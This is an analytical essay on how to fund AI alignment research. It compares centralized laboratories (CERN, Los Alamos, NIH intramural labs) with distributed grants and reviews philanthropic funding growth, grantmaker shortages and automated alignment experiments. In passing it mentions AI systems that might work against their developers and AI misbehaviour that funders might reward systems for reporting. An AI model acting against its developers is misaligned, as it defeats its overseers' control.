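The Manhattan Project put its bomb designers in one laboratory, while the Human Genome Project divided its work among about 20 centers. Both succeeded, so these examples don't show whether a government should build one institute for alignment or pay hundreds of separate groups. Studies of papers and grants mostly favor spreading the money, but few compare a central laboratory with anything else. The best argument for a single center is that some research needs a machine too expensive to build twice.

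### Team size and new ideas

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published a later version in 2019. To score a paper, they sorted later papers into those that cite it but none of its sources (N_F), those that cite it together with at least one source (N_B), and those that cite only the sources (N_R). The paper's disruption index is

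D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

If 60 later papers cite a paper without its sources, 20 cite it with its sources and 20 cite only the sources, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means the paper has replaced the work it built on. A score near −1 means later papers still cite the older work alongside it, so the paper has developed an existing idea.

As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and his co-authors compared each scientist's work in teams of different sizes.

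Two of the study's results make it less useful for alignment. Small teams were not consistently more disruptive in computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the data covered only journals. Much alignment research also appears at conferences. Small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large ones, perhaps because reviewers were cautious or because the teams felt bound to their submitted plans. A public program could pay for small teams and still lose the benefit by holding them to detailed proposals.

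*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) argues that the main finding is largely a measurement error. Larger teams cite more sources. A later author is more likely to cite at least one of a paper's references if there are 50 of them than if there are five, and this tends to lower the paper's disruption score whatever the paper contains. Using 47 million papers, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar numbers of references, and the trend reversed. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The new index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it ranks a Nobel-winning paper above an ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index.

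Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu had also led the original study. They object that most references in any list are obscure, and an important paper easily outshines an obscure one, so the new index rates nearly all important work as disruptive. For example, a 1995 paper that reported creating an unusual state of matter in sodium, soon after another team had done it in rubidium, scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. They also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams are still more likely than solo authors to produce the most strongly developmental work.

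That supports only half of the original claim. Large teams could do more of both the work that extends earlier discoveries and the work that displaces them. In any case, both sides count the people who wrote a paper, not the size of the institution. A laboratory of a thousand people can write papers in groups of three, and fifty people at fifty universities can write one together. The dispute matters for how a program divides its staff into teams, but it is little help in deciding how many employers the program should have.

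### A few large grants or many small ones

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. They estimated *b*, the elasticity of a scientist's output with respect to grant money, at between 0.39 and 0.84 for papers and between 0.22 and 0.43 for highly cited papers. If *b* is 0.6, doubling one scientist's grant raises output by 52%, while giving the same money to a second, similar scientist raises the total by 100%. They calculated that two small grants yielded 20% more highly cited papers than one grant twice the size. For total citations, though, they couldn't rule out a *b* of one in any of the three subjects, which would mean that grant size didn't affect the total.

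*Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* calls Fortin and Currie's study a "selective" case study and contrasts it with the view of Hicks and Katz, who think funding should be more concentrated because research performance is so unequal. Most of the evidence supports Fortin and Currie. Of 19 studies of grant size, including theirs, 17 found that larger grants brought no gain, a loss, or diminishing returns above some threshold.

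The largest of the recent studies, *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023), looked at 182,810 grants and counted how often the recipients' papers used keywords that were just becoming popular. Scientists with bigger grants used more of these keywords, but grants below ¥5 million a year produced the most per yen. However, the calculation credits each grant with everything the scientist published in the next six years, including work that other money paid for. This can make small grants look more productive than they are, because the papers a scientist would have published anyway are divided by a smaller sum.

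Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* objects more broadly that such studies show only correlation and count papers instead of discoveries. The NIH has proposed limiting how many grants one scientist can hold, and the paper suggests testing such a limit by random assignment. The NIH announced a similar limit in 2017, which would have affected about 3% of researchers and paid for about 900 new grants, but it dropped the plan within about a month because the plan outraged leading scientists and universities.

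This assumes that there is a second scientist to fund. Alignment has few experienced research leaders, so a funder that split every grant in two would soon be paying people with much less experience. Also, the Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, not large shared equipment. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that small groups often have too few people for members to build on each other's ideas.

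A more direct comparison comes from the NIH, which runs its own laboratories as well as giving grants. In *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues compared 1,594 projects in NIH laboratories with 97,054 outside ones. After adjusting for topic and the scientists' records, they found that outside grants bought more papers and citations per dollar, while the NIH's own laboratories bought more citations in clinical research, which is closer to the agency's purpose. One possible reason is that the NIH can hire people whose interests match its goals. This finding gives some support to a government institute that employs its own alignment researchers, but not to a single research plan, because the NIH's laboratories are many independent groups under one employer.

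### Freedom to change direction

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, appoints scientists for seven years at a time (usually five in the 1990s), often renews them, and lets them change research topics. If it doesn't renew them, it funds them for two more years. The standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a specified project, and reviewers want to see results before they extend it.

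*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, giving more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. It estimates that HHMI's support increased the number of papers by 39% and the number among the 1% most cited by about 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. These extra failures suggest that they took more risks, which is hard to explain if HHMI had merely picked people who would have succeeded anyway.

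But HHMI scientists had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH scientists. The blog Nintil, which found no published challenge to the study, argued that the two groups differed too much for statistics to correct for it. By the end of their careers, the best of the 393 prize winners in the NIH group had 38 papers in the top 1%, while the best of the 73 HHMI scientists had 144. Azoulay told MIT News that the study does not conclude that the NIH should become HHMI. The study also leaves open how far the HHMI program could expand, since only exceptional scientists qualify.

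An alignment program could offer long appointments with one site or many. These appointments would suit the few dozen people with strong records, but HHMI's method is little help in choosing among thousands of newcomers.

### Managers who can start and stop projects

The US Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, in 1958, after Sputnik. DARPA centralizes decisions but has no laboratories of its own. It employs about 100 program managers, mostly scientists and engineers who stay for three to five years. A manager proposes a technical goal and, if the agency's leaders agree, pays companies and university groups to work on different parts of it. Reviewers advise, but the manager has much more say over what to fund than an NIH official does. The manager also sets milestones, moves money toward groups that meet them and can end the contracts of groups that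 don't.

DARPA's supporters cite hand-picked successes, such as the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and the agency's early funding for RNA vaccines. DARPA also spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on Strategic Computing, a program that failed to produce the machine intelligence it was meant to.

Better evidence comes from ARPA-E, an energy agency that copied the model. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that its managers tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer liked them very much. An agency that ranked proposals by average score would have turned many of these down. In 2020 Goldstein and three colleagues compared 25 startups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean-energy startups. The 25 patented more than any comparison group but did no better in business than other clean-energy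 startups. The sample is small, and ARPA-E may simply have chosen better inventors.

The power to stop projects seems to conflict with HHMI's patience. Nintil discusses a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which funding many projects and quickly ending those that look unpromising produces the most breakthroughs. Nintil objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed, whereas scientists who expect a funder to lose patience won't propose slow ones. In alignment, quick decisions make sense for experiments on current models, because such experiments can fail within weeks, but much less sense for theory that may produce no results for years.

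The ARPA model also needs many good managers. DARPA's budget is about $4 billion a year, or $40 million per manager. At that rate, a $10 billion alignment program would need 250 managers, half as many people as Byrd counted in the whole safety field in 2024. The program could run with fewer if much of the money went to computing.

### Why CERN has one main site

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, had to be a joint effort because no member country wanted to pay for its machines alone. An accelerator uses magnets to bend particles around a ring, and faster particles are harder to bend. The highest energy a proton can reach, in billions of electronvolts, is approximately

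0.3 × magnetic field (in teslas) × bending radius (in meters)

CERN's Large Hadron Collider has 8.3-tesla magnets and a bending radius of 2,800 meters, which allow a proton beam energy of about 7,000 GeV. Two rings half as large, with the same magnets, would each reach 3,500 GeV. Dividing the budget between two such sites would therefore rule out any experiment that needs 7,000 GeV.

CERN grew one accelerator at a time. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and its first machine started in 1957. A larger one followed in 1959, then a 7-kilometer ring in 1976 and a 27-kilometer ring in 1989. The Large Hadron Collider started in 2008 in the 1989 ring's tunnel, and its protons still pass through the 1959 machine on the way. At each stage, governments could see how the laboratory had done with the last machine before paying for the next.

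In the 1980s the United States planned to build the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometer ring, in a single step at a new site in Texas. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, and Congress canceled the project in 1993 after spending about $2 billion.

CERN centralized its particle accelerator but left much of the research to others. It has a few thousand employees, while more than 10,000 visiting scientists work on its experiments. Two rival teams, each with about 3,000 scientists, built detectors of different designs for the Large Hadron Collider. In 2012 they independently reported the same new particle, the Higgs boson. A large science can also grow without a central machine. *Big Biology* describes how biology expanded as a network of separate sites linked by computers.

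### Whether a computing cluster is like an accelerator

One kind of alignment experiment does resemble CERN's. Testing whether a training method still works on a model as large as the best commercial ones requires training a model of that size on many thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. Ten groups with a tenth of the chips each would find this very hard.

Unlike a particle accelerator, a trained model can be copied, so hundreds of teams could run different experiments on it at the same time. Many other alignment experiments use small models and need only part of a cluster for a few days. Most of the field could therefore share a cluster by taking turns, as astronomers do with a telescope. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) describes access to observing time as the incubator for small teams in astronomy.

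Companies have already built the most capable models, so a government might get more from negotiating access to them than from training its own. Anyone can send a commercial model questions and read its answers, but researchers who want to examine the calculations inside it or change its training need either its weights (the numbers set during training) or a company willing to run the experiments for them. Companies guard the weights closely because a thief could use them to run the model and a competitor could learn from them.

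Chips also become outdated within several years, whereas CERN still runs an accelerator from 1959. An alignment program that built the world's best cluster would have to keep replacing it. The program could rent computers to avoid being stuck with old ones, but a commercial data center may not be secure enough for the most sensitive models.

### Blueprints for a joint laboratory

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" modeled partly on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. The project would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and advanced models. The paper lists two main objections to its own proposal. The project might not get good enough access to companies' models, and drawing safety researchers away from frontier labs might not be worthwhile.

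These two problems make each other worse. Researchers who leave a frontier lab lose early access to its models and some of their influence over how the lab trains them. If the project's models are a year behind, these researchers may do less useful work there than in their old jobs, and the best of them won't come. The second objection is much weaker for a project that recruits mainly from universities, where researchers already have little access to frontier models.

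Sastry, Heim and colleagues raise the similar idea of a "CERN for AI Safety" in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on how governments could use their control of computing power.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most elaborate plan, but for a different kind of project, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would build frontier AI together. They would agree on and run a pilot, increase their investment according to the results, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. Starting with a pilot is sensible for the same reasons that gradual growth worked for CERN.

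Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power. By 2030 the largest training run could need a five-gigawatt data center and investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield says the case for a central project would be much weaker if progress came from better algorithms, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Alignment researchers inside such a project would have the access that Ho and colleagues worry about. But most of the money would go toward making AI more capable, and if the project absorbed every rival, no competitor would be left to expose flaws in its training methods.

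### Shared computers and separate teams

The director of a single laboratory can move people quickly, as Oppenheimer did when Los Alamos turned to the implosion bomb in 1944. Separate groups might need a year to apply for new grants and hire. But speed helps less if nobody knows where to move people, and alignment researchers haven't agreed on which approach to move them to.

Security is a better reason for one center. Some alignment research uses models that would be dangerous if stolen, and one building is easier to guard against foreign spies than fifty. But researchers who work on theory, or on models that anyone can download, don't need to be in that building.

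The main argument for many groups is that the researchers in a single institution can all be wrong at once. In the earlier example, ten routes that shared one assumption had just under a 50% chance of producing a success, compared with 89% for ten independent routes. Splitting the ten between two centers with independent assumptions would give 71%, more than half of the gain from making all ten independent. But two centers that hired from the same few laboratories and read the same papers might easily share their assumptions. The second center would then add much less.

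One center is also easier to cancel, and easier for a few people to control. Congress ended the Super Collider with one decision, and a few leaders of the Human Brain Project controlled money that went partly to their own work. Hundreds of grants spread across many universities don't depend on any one project or director, although a government can still cut the whole budget.

A program could compromise, as CERN does, by centralizing the expensive machine and leaving the research to independent teams. For alignment, that would mean a secure data center holding advanced models, with teams elsewhere running experiments on them remotely without being able to copy the weights. A core staff would maintain the computers and carry out the few training runs that need the whole cluster. This seems better than either extreme, because the program would get most of the benefits of sharing by pooling computers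 and could still keep most of the benefits of having separate teams. It would still depend on companies providing their models or on the government paying to train good ones.

One weakness of the compromise is that someone must decide which experiments get to use the computers. If one committee approves every large experiment, its opinions can restrict the field as much as a laboratory director's could. Astronomers partly address this problem by letting a telescope's director allocate some of the observing time without a committee. In 1995 Robert Williams used his share of time on the Hubble Space Telescope to photograph a nearly empty patch of sky for ten days, against the advice of some leading astronomers, and found about 3,000 galaxies. An alignment program could go further and give each of several ARPA-style managers a fixed share of the computing time, so that a team turned down by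 one could ask another.

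## How the alignment field has absorbed new money since 2024

Between 2024 and 2026, Coefficient Giving increased its yearly commitments to AI safety about sixfold, or roughly 140% a year. That is much faster than the NIH budget grew during its doubling or Apollo's contractors grew in the 1960s. The alignment field has therefore already been through the kind of surge that a government program would bring, though from a much lower base. It is harder to determine what the money achieved than where it went, because there is no similar field that went without the money, and AI models improved enormously over the same two years.

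### Where the money came from

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

Grants have become larger. Going by the public lists in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, the average grant from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, and the lists leave out several of the biggest grants. Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving agreed to give him $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

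Coefficient Giving also encourages the organizations it funds to ask for more computing and for salaries high enough to attract the best people. Some of the increase will therefore raise the pay of people already doing the work, as Goolsbee's results would predict, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much.

Other funders have grown even faster in proportion. These are the bulletin's estimates, in millions of dollars:

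| | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

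The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $409 million, higher than Coefficient's own $351 million, because the bulletin counts a wider set of grants. Several of the 2026 figures are uncertain. Longview's comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's is an upper limit that also covers other causes. The OpenAI Foundation's is a guess, because by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI safety and related work. Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million.

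Much more money may follow. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic listed in November 2026. But the money for examining AI companies would then depend on those companies' value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years, and one person Chen consulted guessed 10% or more. Chen suspects that the field's older donors also have a lot of money in AI. A government program would give the field at least one large source of income that didn't fall automatically with AI share prices.

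### Sixty small grants and one large one

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a conventional call for proposals. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

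Many of the winners work in fields other than alignment. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Myers found that scientists want a lot of money to change topic, and the Alignment Project avoided some of that cost by letting people use methods they already knew.

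The Alignment Project's grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI says its contribution would pay for additional projects that reviewers had already approved, so at that point the Alignment Project had more good proposals than it could fund.

The call would not have stayed short of money for long if its budget had grown, though. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 winners, the average grant was £450,000. At that average, funding the other 41 full proposals would have cost about £18 million, and funding all 800 applications, including those staff rejected at the first stage, would have cost £360 million (about $480 million). That is less than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Larger grants would attract more applications, but a government couldn't spend billions of dollars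 a year through calls of this kind.

Smaller funds have found the same thing. Grantmaking.ai, a new platform, had $1 million to give away in the summer of 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but it could afford to fund only 33. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding all 91 would have cost $2.8 million.

Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Resolution plans to have AI systems do part of the theoretical work on alignment. Its funding is more than four times the Alignment Project's total and took six weeks from the first conversation to the final confirmation.

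Of the $160 million, $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution expects to pay well above what universities and nonprofits usually pay, though it can't match the equity that frontier labs offer. It will also pass on a small part of the money to other groups.

Making a third of the grant conditional is a good way to handle uncertainty about how much money the team can use well. Neither side has to predict how many able people will accept jobs, because that third is paid only if they do. A government could write its contracts the same way. But $160 million for one team buys a single view of the problem, and the Alignment Project's 60 teams are much less likely to all be wrong for the same reason.

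Irving's move also shows a risk for public programs. When a senior official leaves to run a charitably funded research group, the government loses some of its ability to run a program, even though the field gains a laboratory. According to TNW, Berger has said that the American and British government institutes struggle to keep their staff.

### The shortage of grantmakers

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog 2026), written by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, reports that a lack of staff time limits the organization's impact. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and might direct more than $100 million. Hiring one fewer person usually delays that money by another year. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it planned to, and in May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few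 people had applied.

The blog The Counterfactual estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. It reports that three people at Coefficient Giving gave away $140 million for technical safety research in one year. That is about $47 million each, slightly more than the $40 million a year that each DARPA program manager handles.

Several readers of lukeprog's post doubted that the shortage was real. The writer Scott Alexander named five organizations that could make good use of another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop using temporary evaluators if it doesn't.

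lukeprog replied that good organizations can lack money for several reasons. Some want other donors so that they don't depend on Coefficient Giving, and some are waiting for a grantmaker to look at their plans. Others could do something useful with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving expects to get elsewhere. Only the second of these is a shortage of grantmakers.

The better argument for a shortage of grantmakers is that helping new projects start takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Most of the new staff time at Coefficient Giving would go into finding gaps in the field, designing organizations to fill them and recruiting founders. A government that only ran open calls would need fewer grantmakers, but it would get only the projects that somebody already wanted to do.

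In the comments, Marcus Abramovitch, who also makes grants, estimated that there are about 28 people working full time on AI safety for each grantmaker. He extrapolated from older estimates to about 1,400 people and assumed about 50 grantmakers. He thought this was a light load, since the average organization has perhaps ten staff. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number of people who would join the field if funded matters more than the number already in it. The reply is reasonable, but nobody knows how many people would join.

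A funder could also investigate each grant less thoroughly. Julian Hazell, who moved from Coefficient Giving to Astralis, thinks the field's funders have already started to do this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 gives some idea of how much work temporary staff can handle. The fund had estimated $14 million to $28 million in grants, and its evaluators recommended $63 million. But the organizers admitted to confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and some recommended grants never went ahead. Growth may not have caused all of these problems, since some arose from disagreements about which projects deserved money.

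Funders also hire from each other. Michael Belinsky, who ran the AI safety program at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced winners from any of its three calls for proposals that year, although decisions on two were due in the summer. A government agency that recruited experienced grantmakers would slow down the funders it hired them from.

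### Researchers, mentors and generalists

Most newcomers enter alignment research through a fellowship, a program of several months in which they do a project under an experienced mentor. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Together they were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, which is more than Abramovitch's estimate of the whole workforce.

MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If every program had that rate, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year. The real number is probably lower, because MATS is unusually selective and some people attend more than one fellowship. But even if only half of the graduates stayed, organizations would have to find jobs and supervisors for at least 1,000 new people.

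The number of people who want to join the field is growing even faster. SPAR, a large research training program run by the nonprofit Kairos, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier (Kairos, 2026). Kairos expects to accept more than 500. Many of the additional applicants are weaker, but Kairos says the number of strong ones has also risen.

So there are plenty of beginners. People in the field disagree about which other kinds of worker are scarce:

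- **Senior researchers and mentors.** John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organizations have too few experienced researchers to supervise beginners, so they hire only beginners who need little supervision.
- **Generalists.** Kairos argued in April 2026 that the biggest gap was now in people who can run organizations, events and recruitment.
- **Founders.** lukeprog says that there are too few people to start the new organizations that Coefficient Giving wants, though grantmakers can find more of them by spending longer on the search.

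These claims mostly come from organizations that train or hire the people they describe as scarce. Kairos runs a program for generalists, and lukeprog's post was a job advertisement. The claims may still be right, but this makes it hard to rank the shortages. Mentors, heads of operations and founders all need several years of experience, and jobs for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. A bigger budget can bring in experienced people from other industries, but they then have to learn the field.

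When Kairos started in 2024, it estimated that the most promising people in its programs would need one to three years to make a useful contribution. It now thinks they need five to nine months, mainly because they feel more urgency. Some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs. This is Kairos's own assessment of its best participants, roughly the top tenth in one program and the top third in another, so the typical recruit surely takes longer. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a program lasting only a few years could still benefit from training people at the beginning.

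Kairos has grown from three employees in January 2026 to 12 now. It plans to have 18 by the end of the year and has $50 million from Coefficient Giving to spend over two years. Kairos searched its records and found about 80 former participants who now work full time at leading AI safety organizations, a count it considers conservative. It achieved this with a very small staff, so we can infer little from that count about what a much larger Kairos will do.

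### What grantmakers think a researcher is worth

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (about 2024, before most of the surge) describes one attempt to value people and money on the same scale. A blogger asked readers with experience in alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare the value of various things, using one additional technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS as the unit. Of the 61 people who answered, the blogger excluded 11, mostly for failing a question that checked whether they had understood the task.

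The median answer implied that giving $1 million to a good grantmaker was worth as much as creating eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. Separating technical people from policy people or giving more weight to experienced respondents made little difference. But individual answers varied widely, many respondents found the questions ambiguous, and the sample consisted of one blog's readers. The blogger recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point.

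A commenter who helps run MATS rounded that amount to $100,000 and pointed out that adding one person to a MATS group cost only a fifth to a quarter as much. Taken at face value, this means the field could add a researcher for about $20,000 to $25,000 and valued one at four or five times that, so it should have spent more on training. Another commenter objected that the last person admitted is usually weaker than the typical one. Most participants have also already spent dozens or hundreds of hours on courses and reading that somebody else paid for.

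The commenter from MATS disagreed about the last person admitted. Each mentor chooses participants by different criteria, so adding a participant often means adding a mentor whom MATS would otherwise have turned away. The sixth MATS group was the largest until then, and its mentors also thought it was the most skilled. That is slight evidence against Ekerdt and Wu's worry that a growing field has to accept less able people, but MATS was then small compared with the number of people who wanted to join.

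The survey's figure of $125,000 per researcher can't hold for very large sums, because it would make $1 billion worth 8,000 researchers, several times Abramovitch's estimate of the whole field's size. The figure can still serve as a rough test for a single grant. To justify its $50 million by this test, Kairos would have to add about 400 researchers, or other workers of equal value, who would not have joined the field anyway. That is five times the number it found in its records.

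### A model of how much the field can use

Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (July 2026) tries to estimate directly how much money the field can absorb. In its model, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders begin to turn their shares into large donations in 2028. The money available for AI safety in a strict sense rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level. But the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of it that year, about four times the $0.22 billion the model gives for 2025.

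The unused money adds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032. The field catches up in 2033 and could use $14.86 billion a year by 2035. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and the results depend heavily on guesses about share prices and donors. If Anthropic's founders owned one percentage point more of the company, yearly funding would rise by about $326 million.

Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, more than the model projected the whole field could use in 2028, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The model defines AI safety more narrowly. Its figure for 2025 is only 63% of what Coefficient Giving says it committed that year and 39% of the bulletin's total for all funders. Many of the new grants also last several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their developers, is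 getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three.

The table shows the effect of both corrections, in billions of dollars. The third column assumes that the model's share of the total stayed the same in 2026. The last column also assumes that organizations spend half of each year's grants in that year and half in the next.

| | Committed in 2026 | Within the model's definition | Spent in 2026 |
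|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| All funders | 1.85 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

If the field's capacity grew by the same percentage each year, from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $0.92 billion in 2028, it would be about $0.35 billion in 2026. Actual spending is probably a fifth to a third above that. If the average grant lasted three years, however, Coefficient Giving's figure would drop to $0.32 billion, slightly below the $0.35 billion. So the estimate for 2028 may be somewhat low, but the large commitments reported in headlines don't refute it.

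The later figures look less cautious. Capacity would have to grow by an average of 49% a year for seven years to go from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035. Apollo's contractors grew faster than that, but only for five years.

Comparisons of this kind can't test whether the field absorbs money responsibly, because organizations can spend almost any sum a funder will give them. Finding the field's real absorptive capacity requires measuring what the money bought.

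### What the money has bought

People in the field have strong opinions about how much money alignment research can absorb, but very little data. The Counterfactual argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work on the risks from AI. Its author would spend the first few billion on films, advertising, lobbying and election campaigns, which other industries already know how to run. The same post suggests offering senior researchers $500,000 to $1 million a year to leave jobs making AI more capable. A thousand people at the top of that range would cost $1 billion a year, so research could absorb billions if enough of them accepted. It is less clear whether they would do good alignment research.

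At the other extreme, *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that funders allocate $1 billion to $50 billion a year over the next two to three years. They already allocate roughly the lower amount. The upper amount relies on AI systems doing much of the work, because there aren't enough people to do it.

An estimate that circulated online in the spring of 2026 fell between these views. It put the next grant at several times less useful than the average one, because funders had taken the best opportunities first. Doubling yearly spending would roughly halve the value of the next grant again, which matches Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule that each tenfold increase in spending adds the same benefit. That benefit could still be well worth paying for, and the estimate's author thought even the less useful grants were very good. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts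 of money* takes a similar view of the near future. It lists projects that could use up large sums, such as rewards for AI systems that report their own misbehavior, but says donors have much better options for now.

The closest thing to a measurement is Hazell's account of his time at Coefficient Giving, quoted in The Counterfactual. His team tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and it thought the impact of each dollar "stayed about the same", for the weakest grants as well as the best. If so, the elasticity was close to one over that range, as long as the number of grantmakers grew with the money. That would be much higher than the 0.35 to 0.525 in the earlier examples.

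But Hazell was describing his team's opinion of its own grants, and the results of most of them can't have been known within a year. Grantmakers choose grants they expect to do well, so they will expect good results at almost any budget until they run out of plausible proposals. His statement is fair evidence that his team hadn't run out, but poor evidence of how much research the money produced.

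The delay is even longer for the money committed in 2026. An organization that received a grant in August still has to hire people, run experiments and write up the results. Most of the $352 million from that month is probably unspent. If alignment research improves over the next two years, part of the improvement will come from better AI models, which make all researchers faster regardless of who funds them.

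Nobody appears to have published a study of the field's output per dollar before and after 2024. Researchers could do one using the Alignment Project, whose reviewers examined 101 full proposals and funded 60. They could follow the funded and rejected applicants for several years, as Jacob and Lefgren did with scientists who narrowly won or missed an NIH grant. With only 41 rejected proposals, the study would detect only a large effect, and some rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere, which is now fairly easy. The researchers would also have to agree on what counts as progress in alignment.

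## Whether AI labor can replace scarce researchers

Funders usually can't add experienced researchers as fast as they can add money. The number of principal investigators barely changed while the NIH budget doubled, and alignment organizations now compete for a few mentors and founders. But a government can buy large amounts of computing power at a roughly steady price, so if AI systems could do alignment research, much of the historical evidence would no longer apply.

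In the budget-to-progress formula, yearly progress grows as B^(ke/(1+e)). If adding labor doesn't raise its hourly cost, the exponent rises to k. With k = 0.7, a tenfold budget buys 5.0 times the progress, compared with 2.2 times when e is 1. This assumes that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by writing code, running it and acting on the results) can do the work, and that a thousand agents duplicate each other's work no more than a thousand people would.

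### Experiments in automated alignment research

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, gave agents a small version of a central alignment problem: how people can train a system more capable than themselves. A small model played the part of the people. It labeled examples, making some mistakes, and the agents had to train a larger model using only those labels. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

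(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour. Two people working seven eight-hour days at $150 an hour would cost $16,800, so the agents achieved much more for about the same money.

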